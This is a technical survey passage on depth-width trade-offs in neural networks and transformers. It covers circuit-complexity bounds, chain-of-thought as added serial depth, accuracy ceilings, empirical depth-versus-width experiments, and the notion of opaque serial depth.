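Precision does matter below the logarithmic level. If every number has a constant number of bits, an AC0 circuit can compute a forward pass, because attention can no longer count. The proofs for AND/OR circuits then apply without any unproven assumption, and such a transformer can predict the parity of a long string barely better than by guessing.

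### The circuit value problem

The circuit value problem is the standard example of a problem that seems to need many steps. Given a Boolean circuit and a bit for each of its inputs, the task is to find the circuit's output. An ordinary program evaluates the gates one at a time, so it takes 1,000 steps to evaluate a chain of 1,000 gates in which each gate depends on the one before it. Nobody knows a much faster parallel method that works for all circuits.

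The problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and that a shallow circuit of polynomial size can translate any other problem in P into it. The translation makes one copy of the program's memory for each time step and uses a few gates to compute each memory cell from the previous copy. A program that runs for t steps on t cells becomes a circuit of about t² gates, whose pattern is regular enough for a shallow circuit to write out.

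If polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth could solve the circuit value problem, then putting the translation in front of them would solve every problem in P at polylogarithmic depth. So if P contains any inherently serial problem, the circuit value problem is one. Theorists write the assumption that P contains such a problem as P ≠ NC, where NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth can solve.

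Many familiar tasks are P-complete too. Depth-first search explores a graph by following edges to new nodes and going back when the current node has no unvisited neighbors. Reif proved in 1985 that deciding which of two nodes the search reaches first is P-complete if it tries the edges in a fixed order.

### How much width the assumptions imply

Results about fixed depth often use a different assumption, TC0 ≠ NC1. Neither assumption is known to imply the other. One of the hardest problems in NC1 is tracking five objects as they are shuffled repeatedly. The problem is just as hard when each shuffle must be one of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. These rearrangements form a group called A5, and the word problem of A5 is to find the combined effect of n of them applied in order.

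If TC0 ≠ NC1, threshold circuits of any fixed depth need superpolynomial size for this problem, meaning that for every depth and every exponent k, circuits with n^k gates fail to solve it for infinitely many input lengths n. A fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision would therefore need superpolynomial width. If P ≠ NC, the same holds for the circuit value problem, even when the depth grows like a fixed power of log n.

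Neither assumption gives an exponential lower bound, because both are compatible with sizes such as n^(log log n). Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) write in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that shallow models need exponentially many weights for inherently serial problems, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NC supports.

For A5, we can at least work out what one simple construction costs. A lookup table for the product of m elements needs an AND gate for each of the 60^m combinations, 60 OR gates for the possible results, and two layers. Several rounds of small tables can replace one large table. For 4,096 elements, the totals are:

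| Elements combined by each table | Layers | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 15 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18 billion |
| 8 | 8 | about 10^17 |
| 16 | 6 | about 8 × 10^30 |
| 64 | 4 | about 4 × 10^115 |
| 4,096 | 2 | about 10^7,283 |

Cutting the depth from 24 layers to 12 multiplies the number of gates by about 1,200, and cutting it from 12 to 6 multiplies the number by more than 10^20. With r rounds, the size grows roughly like 60^(n^(1/r)). If TC0 ≠ NC1, polynomial growth is impossible at any fixed depth, but the smallest possible circuits could still be far smaller than the ones in the table.

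Aaronson wrote in November 2026 of a new feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Such a proof would not by itself imply TC0 ≠ NC1 or P ≠ NC.

### Written steps add depth

A language model can get around the limit on a single pass by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers and then becomes part of the model's input. After T tokens, information can have gone through T passes in sequence. The model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the computation between two written tokens, is still limited to a single pass.

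To solve the circuit value problem this way, the model writes the value of each gate in turn. For each token, it looks up the values of the gate's inputs in what it has already written and applies the gate. Each token takes a few layers, however deep the circuit is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that fixed-depth transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P. The theorem is unconditional, but the claim that written steps let a transformer solve more problems than a single pass can depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than P.

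A very short chain of thought does not take a transformer beyond TC0. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes ten tokens, each "yes" or "no", before it answers. It could write only 2^10 = 1,024 different texts. A circuit can try them all in parallel, using separate copies of the transformer to check that the model would have written each token. If the model always picks its most likely token, exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. In general, a chain of c·log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary has polynomially many possible texts, so the whole computation stays in TC0. This is the checkpoint construction with tokens in place of the states of a layer.

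### What extra layers add

A logarithmic number of extra layers can do more than a logarithmic number of written tokens, because a layer passes on all the numbers at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers with on the order of log n layers can simulate any finite automaton and can decide whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. To find paths, each round checks whether the paths found so far connect each pair of nodes through some third node. This doubles the path length covered, so ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 steps. These constructions are unconditional, but the proof that fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width can't solve the same problems assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1.

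Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task made of repeated lookups. Each lookup finds the previous occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that came after it. A transformer can do k lookups in about log k layers, because each layer can double the length of the jumps. The matching lower bound is conditional on the assumption that parallel computers with limited memory per machine need about log n rounds to distinguish one cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes. It also applies only to transformers whose width times the number of attention heads stays below about k^(1−ε).

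Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first lower bound for multi-layer transformers that doesn't rely on unproven assumptions. The input lists the tables of L functions, which the transformer must apply one after another. The bound applies to decoders, the type used in most language models, where each position can't attend to later tokens. For every fixed L, a decoder with L layers needs a width of at least n^c, up to factors for the number of heads and the precision, where c is a positive constant that depends on L. With L + 1 layers, a width polynomial in log n is enough.

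The gap between L and L + 1 layers is exponential in the sense that n^c is exponentially larger than a power of log n. But n^c is still polynomial in the length of the text, and c shrinks very quickly as L grows. Applying a fixed number of functions is also easy enough to be in AC0. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any task needs a width too large to build, and it avoids the difficulty of proving lower bounds for TC0 by considering only narrow networks.

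In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) show that a two-layer transformer can read a list of a graph's edges and carry out a depth-first search, writing down each node it visits. For a graph with N nodes, it can choose every next step correctly if the product of its width, number of heads and precision is of order N·log N. The first layer attaches each edge's starting node to its end node. In the second layer, one attention head identifies any edges to unvisited nodes and another finds the node to return to.

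With a single layer, the same product must be at least of order N², and the proof relies on no assumption. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, that is a million bits instead of about 10,000. An edge's start and end are separate tokens, and a single layer cannot join them before the final position reads them, so the heads must carry information about every edge to that position at once.

More layers let the network look further ahead before each step. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can test whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps of the current node through some unvisited neighbour. That is 129 steps with ten layers and 1,025 with thirteen. For each edge, the network stores the set of nodes within reach of both ends, and each extra layer combines these sets to double their radius.

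This exponential growth is an upper bound, because Ma and Sojoudi construct the deep networks but don't prove that shallower ones would have to be much wider. Their lower bound covers only one layer. Their theorem about learning applies to the two-layer network with its first layer fixed in advance, so it doesn't show that training would find the look-ahead. They note that the look-ahead test by itself doesn't guarantee shorter paths or a faster search in the worst case.

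Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, derive a minimum error that extra width can't remove for search trees deeper than a multiple of the number of layers. But they assume that the number of layers limits how deep a tree one pass can handle, so their result is much weaker evidence than Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem.

### The ceiling of a task

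These limits concern exact solutions, but a language model only has to be right often. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a shallow computation can be right. For fixed d and s, it defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any threshold circuit of depth at most d and size at most n^s can reach on random inputs of length n. The circuit may use random bits. Both d and s must stay fixed as n grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit can store the correct answer to every input.

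If someone replaces a model's written steps with text that doesn't depend on them, such as a row of dots, the model computes its final answer in a single pass over the question and the dots. That pass is a shallow circuit, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits, however it was trained. This theorem is unconditional, but applying it to a task requires knowing that task's ceiling.

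For A5, the ceiling is 1/60 plus a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so a shallow circuit can do no better than guess. The claim goes back to Miles and Viola (2013) and depends on TC0 ≠ NC1. The proof turns any input g_1, …, g_n into a random one by choosing random elements h_0, …, h_n and replacing each g_i with

h_(i−1)^(−1) · g_i · h_i.

In the product of the new elements, every h except the first and last cancels against its neighbour, so the original product can be recovered from the new one. Suppose a shallow circuit is right slightly more often than chance on random inputs. Running it on many random versions of the same input gives a pattern of right and wrong answers, and the structure of A5 ensures that only the true product fits this pattern. The combined circuit is still shallow and solves every input, which contradicts the assumption that no shallow circuit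 can.

He and colleagues use a slightly stronger assumption, that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large n and not just at infinitely many. With the usual assumption, the bound holds at infinitely many lengths. The ceilings of their other tasks have a different status:

| Task | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Proved |
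| Word problem of A4 × Z5, a solvable group | 1/60 | 1 | Proved |
| Word problem of S5, all 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | Proved that a circuit can reach it; that none can beat it is conditional |
| Word problem of A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | Conditional |
| Parity, with constant precision and AC0 circuits | 1/2 | 1/2 | Proved |
| Mathematics benchmarks | Varies | Unknown | – |

The accuracy ceiling for S5 is twice the accuracy of guessing because a shallow circuit can compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible answers.

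Ceilings also depend on which inputs are likely. If nearly all inputs to the A5 problem contain at most three elements other than the identity, a shallow circuit can find and multiply them. The ceiling is then close to 1, although the worst case is as hard as before. He and colleagues still call such a task inherently serial, because they use the term for anything outside TC0. Under the stricter definition based on polylogarithmic depth, no version of the A5 problem is inherently serial, since circuits of logarithmic depth can solve it.

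### Erasing the steps

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, to solve word problems by writing the running product after each element. On A5, these models were always right at every length tested, up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%).

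This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for the ceiling, because accuracy also fell to chance on the two groups whose ceiling is 1. A model that has only learned to read its answer from written steps may fail without them even if a single pass could solve the task.

Models trained to answer without writing anything first are more informative. Their accuracy on A5 collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, but a model with eight layers still got 89% right at 64. Counting from the start of the input, models could correctly track about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers multiplied the length by almost four. Combining tables in pairs would in principle let this length grow exponentially with the number of layers, though the limit of 128 elements may have held down the figure for eight layers.

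These lengths depend on training as well as on the architecture's limits. At 128 elements, models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right on A4 × Z5, although shallow circuits can solve that problem completely. Models trained to write only every k-th running product also stayed at chance on longer inputs for every k above 1. A lookup table can multiply two elements in a single pass, so for small k the architecture's limits can't explain this failure.

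The researchers then tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on two years of AIME, an American competition for high-school students. Replacing the models' written reasoning with filler reduced accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and by 0.69 on the 2025 AIME.

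The losses show that these models rely heavily on what they write. They don't show that the problems are beyond every shallow network, because nobody knows the highest score a shallow network could reach on these benchmarks. Each benchmark is also a finite list of questions, which a large enough lookup table could answer, so any such limit would have to be defined for a version of the task that includes arbitrarily long problems.

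The models seem to find their answers gradually as they write. When Qwen3-32B could keep only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, it solved 33% of the problems, and the correct answer appeared in that half for 38% of all problems. With three quarters of its reasoning, it solved 60%, and the correct answer appeared for 68%.

Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model and benchmark, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning, even though the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts.

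## Experiments that trade depth against width

A depth separation covers every shallow network below a certain width, including those that no training method would find. A training experiment compares only a few networks, with the weights that training produced. It can show whether an extra layer helps more than extra width on a particular task, but it can't confirm an exponential lower bound.

### Learning a ball

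*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) reports an experiment on a function with a proved gap between shallow and deeper networks. Safran and Shamir trained networks to output 1 inside the unit ball and 0 outside it, using 500,000 points in 100 dimensions. The points had random directions, and their distances from the origin were spread evenly between 0 and 2.

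The depth-3 network had hidden layers of 100 and 20 units and about 10,000 parameters. It reached a clearly lower error than depth-2 networks with 100, 200, 400 and 800 hidden units, although the largest of these had about 80,000 parameters. Doubling the shallow network's width from 100 to 200 units reduced its error much more than either of the next two doublings.

The paper's lower bound for depth 2, like Safran and Lee's, applies only to errors below order 1/d⁴ and a particular distribution of inputs. The proof starts from Eldan and Shamir's hard function, a combination of about d² balls of different sizes. If shallow networks could approximate each ball with an error well below 1/d⁴, their sum would be a shallow network that approximates the whole function well, which Eldan and Shamir had ruled out.

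In 100 dimensions, 1/d⁴ is 10^−8, ignoring constants. An error that small would be invisible on a plot of the training curves, where the experimental gap is obvious. The theorem and the experiment also use different distributions, so the theorem doesn't predict the gap. Overfitting can't explain it, because the shallow networks also did worse on the training points. Safran and Shamir conclude that the shallow networks can't represent the ball well enough. But gradient descent may have missed better weights, and all five networks used the same learning-rate schedule.

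### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

An older experiment shows why a shallow network's failure is hard to interpret. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks to recognise speech sounds in the TIMIT recordings. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLUs each had an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 23.1% for a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units. Both had about 12 million parameters. Widening the shallow network to 400,000 units didn't help.

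They then trained the shallow networks to reproduce the averaged output scores of nine convolutional networks instead of the correct labels. With 8,000 units, the error rate fell to 21.6%, slightly below that of the network with three hidden layers. With 400,000 units, it fell to 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single convolutional network. Since 8,000 hidden units were enough to do better, the shallow networks' worse result with the correct labels was a failure of training.

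The comparison favours the shallow network in one respect, because the network with three hidden layers was trained without a teacher. Matching the deeper network's error rate is also a weaker result than matching its output on every input.

Imitation worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ba and Caruana had to give the shallow network a convolutional layer, in which each unit reads a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the experiment with a better teacher, which got 93.8% of the test images right. They also ran an automated search for the best training settings and layer widths for each kind of student. These are some of the students' accuracies:

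| Student network | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

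Each convolutional student also has one fully connected hidden layer. The smallest student with two convolutional layers beat the largest with one, which had more than 30 times as many parameters. Without convolution, going from two hidden layers to five made the larger students worse. As with circuits, how much depth helps depends on what each layer can compute.

Urban and colleagues kept the students roughly as large as the deep networks they imitated, so the results don't show how a far larger shallow student would do. Increasing the student with one convolutional layer from 10 to 31.6 million parameters improved it by only 0.4 percentage points. This could mean that a shallow network needs vastly more parameters to match a deep one, or that this kind of training limits how well the student can do.

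### Simulated robots

Depth has made a large difference in some recent reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals and scored them by how many of 1,000 time steps they spent near the goal. On a task with a humanoid robot, networks with four hidden layers scored 12.6 and networks with 64 scored 649.

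Extra width helped much less. Eight hidden layers of 256 units beat four layers of 2,048 units on all three tasks. The wide network has 32 times as many weights between its hidden layers, so the deep network's advantage can't come from having more parameters.

The deep network's advantage could come from better data, because the robot generates its own training data and a better network explores more. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. So depth helped both with exploring and with learning from the same data.

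On several tasks the score jumps at a particular depth, such as 64 layers in a maze where the humanoid has to get around a wall. The benefit depends on the training method, so these depths aren't lower bounds for the tasks, which would hold for every method. In that maze, networks of ordinary size trained with a different algorithm, SAC, did at least as well as the 64-layer ones, and SAC gained nothing from more than four layers. When the robot learned from fixed datasets instead of exploring, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced the score in two of three environments.

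### Wide or deep language models

A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so doubling the number of layers at a fixed parameter count means making each layer about 30% narrower. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue that language models should be wider rather than deeper. They trained 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and conclude that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. By these estimates, a model trained with 100 times the compute should have about 1.7 times as many layers and be about 4.8 times as wide.

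The paper derives these exponents from constants in an earlier study, not from the 30 models. It assumes that the loss depends on a model's shape only through its total number of parameters, but then all shapes of the same size are equally good and no best shape exists. Substituting the constants into the paper's formulas also gives 0.28 for both exponents.

Fahim and Karim trained language models of different depths and compared their loss, which is measured in nats and is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next token. At about 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.847 with 12 layers, 2.821 with 24, 2.839 with 48 and 2.978 with 80. At 3 billion, 40 layers did best. At 7 billion, they trained only two models, and the loss was 0.12 lower with 32 layers than with 64.

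Very deep and narrow models did worse at every size, but so did the shallowest ones at 1 and 3 billion parameters. Fahim and Karim recommend never using more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. Their best models at the three sizes exceed this limit, with 24, 40 and 32 layers where the rule allows 19 to 21.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares 9 layers with 36 at 1.01 billion parameters and equal compute, and the deeper model is consistently better. This is compatible with Fahim and Karim's measurements, since their shallowest model of that size has more than 9 layers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best number of layers rose from 6 to 40 over that range, and they estimate that depth should grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.46,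 and width as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. This is the reverse of Fahim and Karim's conclusion, but the models are very small, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that the rule holds for large ones.

Theory doesn't settle how to trade depth against width. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory can't justify even the common practice of increasing the two in proportion.

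### How the layers connect

Some of the disagreement may come from the way layers pass on their results. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared this design with nine others at about 400 million parameters, after searching for the best learning rate for each. Two of the alternatives benefited consistently from depth. Hyper-connections keep several running totals and mix them, and full attention residuals let each layer take a weighted average of all earlier outputs. The losses were:

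| Connection between layers | 16 layers of width 1,216 | 32 layers of width 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Both alternatives kept improving up to 70 layers of width 640. In the standard design, added depth hurt performance even with a well-chosen learning rate. This result supports Fahim and Karim's finding for that design but not for transformers in general.

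*DepthBench* also measures how much the order of the layers matters. In the 32-layer models, swapping two later layers changed the loss by more than 15% for only about 8% of pairs in the standard design, compared with 35% with hyper-connections and 46% with full attention residuals. Many later layers of a standard transformer therefore make small, partly interchangeable corrections. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests looking for architectures that encourage layers to build on one another.

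The networks in the separation theorems rely on composing their layers. Each layer of Telgarsky's sawtooth network folds the result of the previous one, and the order of the layers in Safran's networks is essential. If a trained model instead uses its layers mainly for small corrections, adding more of them doesn't test what composition can achieve.

### Training difficulty and unequal costs

Deeper networks are harder to train, as one of Fahim and Karim's comparisons shows. At width 512, a model with 24 layers had a higher loss than one with 16 (3.468 against 3.435). The deeper model could have matched the other exactly if its eight extra layers had added nothing to the running total, so its higher loss is due to a failure of training, or to chance, since each model was trained only once. Fahim and Karim blame training signals that weaken on the way back to the earliest layers. In Ba and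 Caruana's experiments, the shallow network was the one that training had kept from performing as well as it could.

Models with the same number of parameters can also need different amounts of computation. The main matrix multiplications take about the same number of operations at any shape, but the number needed to compare positions in attention grows with layers × width, which rises as a model of fixed size gets deeper. In *DepthBench*, processing 4,096 tokens with the standard design takes about 3.0 trillion operations at 16 layers and 4.4 trillion at 70. Running time can grow even faster, because layers have to run one after another. For the simulated humanoid, training took 1.5 hours with four hidden layers and 11 hours with 64.

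If two models have the same total number of parameters, the narrower one has more of them in its layers because its vocabulary tables are smaller. In *DepthBench*, the layers of the 400-million-parameter models contain 284 million parameters at depth 16 and 345 million at depth 70. A separate comparison with about 300 million parameters in the layers showed the same trend, so this difference doesn't explain the benefit of depth there.

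In Fahim and Karim's comparison at 7 billion parameters, the shallower model had about 8% more parameters and 11% more training compute. Under the scaling law they cite, loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.076, so the extra parameters account for only about 0.013 of the 0.12 difference in loss.

### What average loss can hide

Most text doesn't require long computations. Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial problems. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most instances of a problem that is inherently serial in the worst case.

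Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a long A5 word problem, which has 60 possible answers. On such a token, a model that can only guess has a loss of ln 60, or about 4.1 nats, while a model that always solves the problem has a loss of 0. Averaged over all the text, the difference is about 0.004 nats. Fahim and Karim give standard errors of 0.006 to 0.011 for their large models, so their experiment couldn't detect a difference this small.

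Separate scores for harder material help somewhat. In *DepthBench*, the deeper models with hyper-connections or full attention residuals also predicted the text of mathematics and science problems better. But these scores still average over many tokens and don't show how many steps each token required.

### Why extra width can help despite an exponential gap

Experiments on functions taken from the theory agree with the theorems that greater depth helps. Depth-3 networks outperform depth-2 networks at approximating the indicator function of a ball, and small transformers need more layers to track longer sequences in the group A5. But Safran and Shamir's widths range only from 100 to 800, and three doublings are too few to distinguish exponential growth from polynomial growth of high degree. For speech, photographs, robots and text, there is no theorem to compare the experimental results with.

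Extra width can lower the loss even on a function where a shallow network needs exponentially more units than a deep one. For x², each doubling of the units in a single hidden layer divides the smallest possible error by about four, but at high accuracy the shallow network still needs thousands of times as many units as a deep one.

A language model's loss also averages over many functions. More width may keep lowering that average by improving the predictions for nearly every token, even if the model still can't carry out the long computations that a few tokens need. To find a limit like the one conjectured for A5, an experiment would have to score problems that need long computations separately and make them longer while varying depth and width.

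## Deciding how much depth a task needs when width is limited

A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs about 1.3 × 10^30 units to compute a sawtooth with 2^100 pieces. A computer that evaluated 10^20 units per second would take about 400 years to process a single input. Nobody can build a network that large, so anyone choosing a network for this function needs to compare only those whose width fits in memory, all of which have several hidden layers.

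Depth separations matter in practice because of this argument. It requires a proof that every shallow network for the task is very wide, and that width must be too large to build at the input sizes that matter. Knowing whether the width grows exponentially or polynomially isn't enough to establish the second point. Bortolotto and colleagues' lower bound for depth 2 is of order 2^(d/4)/d², which gives about 2 units for 50 inputs and doesn't reach a billion until about 180 inputs. A width of n^4 is only polynomial, but for a text of 131,072 tokens it is about 3 × 10^20.

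### From a trade-off to a minimum depth

Once we fix the width, a trade-off between depth and width becomes a lower bound on depth. A ReLU network with one input and L hidden layers of m units has at most (m + 1)^L straight pieces, so to produce P pieces it needs

L ≥ log P / log(m + 1).

For the sawtooth with 2^100 pieces, this gives:

| Units available per hidden layer | Fewest hidden layers | Units per layer in a network that works |
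|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 8 | 8,192 |
| 10^6 | 6 | 131,072 |
| 10^9 | 4 | about 34 million |

The networks in the last column divide the 100 applications of the tent map among their hidden layers. They fit within the available width, so the minimums in the table are exact.

Increasing the width 100,000-fold, from 10^4 to 10^9 units, only halves the bound, from eight layers to four. The bound depends on the logarithm of the width, so halving the number of layers requires roughly squaring the width. Going from four hidden layers to two would take about 10^15 units per layer.

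Tolerating some error hardly changes these numbers. To get its average error below about 1/16, a network needs more than a quarter of the sawtooth's pieces, which is more than 2^98. That takes at least 8, 5 and 4 hidden layers at the three widths, respectively.

The calculation is less precise when the best lower bound is far below the best construction. Suppose an AND/OR circuit for the parity of a million bits is limited to 10^26 gates. The block construction needs about 10^34 gates at depth 4 and about 10^14 at depth 5, so depth 5 is enough. Beame's lower bound rules out only depth 2, and the sharper bound for depth 3 rules out depth 3 as well. Whether some circuit of depth 4 would fit is an open question.

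Eight layers are enough to track 4,096 shuffles from the group A5, but nobody has proved that fewer would fail. The eight-layer circuit uses tables that combine eight elements at a time, which fit within 10^26 gates, while tables for sixteen elements don't fit.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (ICLR 2026), Liu and colleagues make a general case for separating depth from width. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine-learning problems requires more serial computation, meaning more steps that depend on one another, and not parallel computation alone. They object that researchers usually report a model's parameters or computation as a single number, as if width and depth were interchangeable.

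The paper cites Valiant, Hajnal and colleagues, Sherstov, Eldan and Shamir, Telgarsky and others for a common pattern in which making a network exponentially wider allows it to be shallower. It then excludes exponentially wide networks because they take too much memory and computation.

The cited theorems support this pattern only under certain conditions. For example, Valiant's assumes there are no NOT gates, and the one by Hajnal and colleagues assumes small weights at depth 2. The paper also states the pattern only as an upper bound.

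Liu and colleagues propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial, meaning that polynomial-size circuits of polylogarithmic depth cannot solve them. These are predicting cellular automata, simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

A simple example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a row is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules describe the whole system. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program. Predicting a cell's value after N steps is P-complete, which means that this problem is inherently serial if any problem in P is.

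The case for Rule 110 rests on its ability to simulate other computations. Updating the row step by step isn't enough to make that case. Rule 90, a similar automaton, sets each cell to the parity of its two neighbours. After 1,024 steps, each cell is the parity of the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right, so a circuit can skip the steps in between.

Physics is similar. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that colliding billiard balls can carry out any computation, so a method that predicts how every arrangement of balls will move must be able to predict the outcome of any program. But most arrangements people want to simulate don't encode programs.

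Liu and colleagues point out that a grade-school word problem corresponds to a graph of arithmetic operations, much like a circuit. A long enough word problem could encode any arithmetic circuit, but ordinary ones involve only a few operations. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several answers that used the same total number of tokens. Voting is only one way to use parallel computation, and another might do as well as the longer chains.

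### Typical inputs and approximate answers

P-completeness concerns only the hardest inputs, not the typical ones. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an approximate answer may be good enough.

A task is average-case serial, as He and colleagues define it, if every constant-depth circuit of polynomial size fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs. A task can be hard in the worst case without meeting this condition, and a shallow circuit may then be right on nearly every input. To conclude that a model needs more depth for good average accuracy, one has to show that the task is average-case serial on the inputs the model will receive.

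A problem can stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. One example is finding the greatest depth at which a gate outputs 1 in a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth to within a fixed factor is P-complete.

Liu and colleagues turned this result into a decision problem. An agent sees a circuit and a simple chain of gates and must commit to one. It then selects gates and receives a reward equal to the depth of the deepest one if all the selected gates output 1. If P contains inherently serial problems, then for every parallel decision rule and every fraction ε, the rule earns less than ε times the best possible reward in some version of this problem. This is still a worst-case result, and Liu and colleagues note that some applications can tolerate very poor results if they are rare.

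Testing existing models doesn't reveal how much depth a task needs either. He and colleagues described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave an object's starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table of what each rotation does to each of the 60 orientations. With their written reasoning removed or replaced by filler, the models were right at most 3% of the time, even with only four rotations. Two rounds of combining tables are enough for four rotations, so the models probably didn't fail for lack of layers.

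### How large is the cost of flattening?

For threshold circuits, the claim that shallow circuits need exponential width to match deep ones is mostly conjecture. Krishnan and Mossel point out that no strong lower bounds are known even at depth 3.

Even if P contains inherently serial problems, shallow circuits for them might need only about n^(log log n) gates. Ignoring constants, that is about 9 billion gates for 1,000 inputs, which is few enough to build.

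Training exponentially many weights doesn't necessarily take an exponentially large dataset, although Liu and colleagues also argue that it would. Parkinson and colleagues' results for infinitely wide networks show that a learner can sometimes learn from polynomially many examples even when width is unlimited.

The argument that a task needs depth because a shallow network would be too wide is therefore sound for the sawtooth, and for parity computed with AND and OR gates, because proofs rule out narrower shallow networks. For simulation, planning or mathematics, the argument is a plausible conjecture, and no theorem gives the input size at which a shallow network becomes too large.

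### Counting the levels inside a language model

The same reasoning appears in attempts to measure how much serial computation a language model can do between one written token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this quantity using circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. Adding k numbers then takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ levels of gates, so one layer of a network corresponds to many levels.

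Their small worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 levels, one for a multiplication and one for a ReLU. The second takes 4 because each unit also adds four numbers, and the output takes 3. This network of depth 3 therefore takes 9 levels in total.

The depth of a network in this sense is the smallest number of levels in any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. This minimum does not depend on how programmers divide the network into layers. Finding it is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write down one such circuit and count its levels, which gives an upper bound.

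A language model's opaque serial depth is the longest path through its computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a token of text. For an ordinary transformer, this is a single pass through the layers, however much the model writes. For a model that fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times without writing anything, it would be about 1,000 passes.

### Why circuit size needs a cap

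Without a limit on size, a lookup table could replace any network. For an input of n bits, combining the table's entries with two-input OR gates takes n levels, so the whole table is slightly more than n levels deep.

A lookup table is no shortcut for current transformers, because a text of 32,768 tokens from Gemma 3's vocabulary of 2^18 tokens contains 589,824 bits, while the network has only a few thousand levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include the limit on size mainly for future architectures. If a model ran 1,000 hidden passes of 5,000 levels each on a prompt of ten tokens, its computation would have five million levels, but a lookup table for the prompt's 180 bits would have fewer than 200. Without a limit on size, the model would therefore count as very shallow. They consider that conclusion unreasonable, since the possibility of storing every answer doesn't explain how the model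 finds it.

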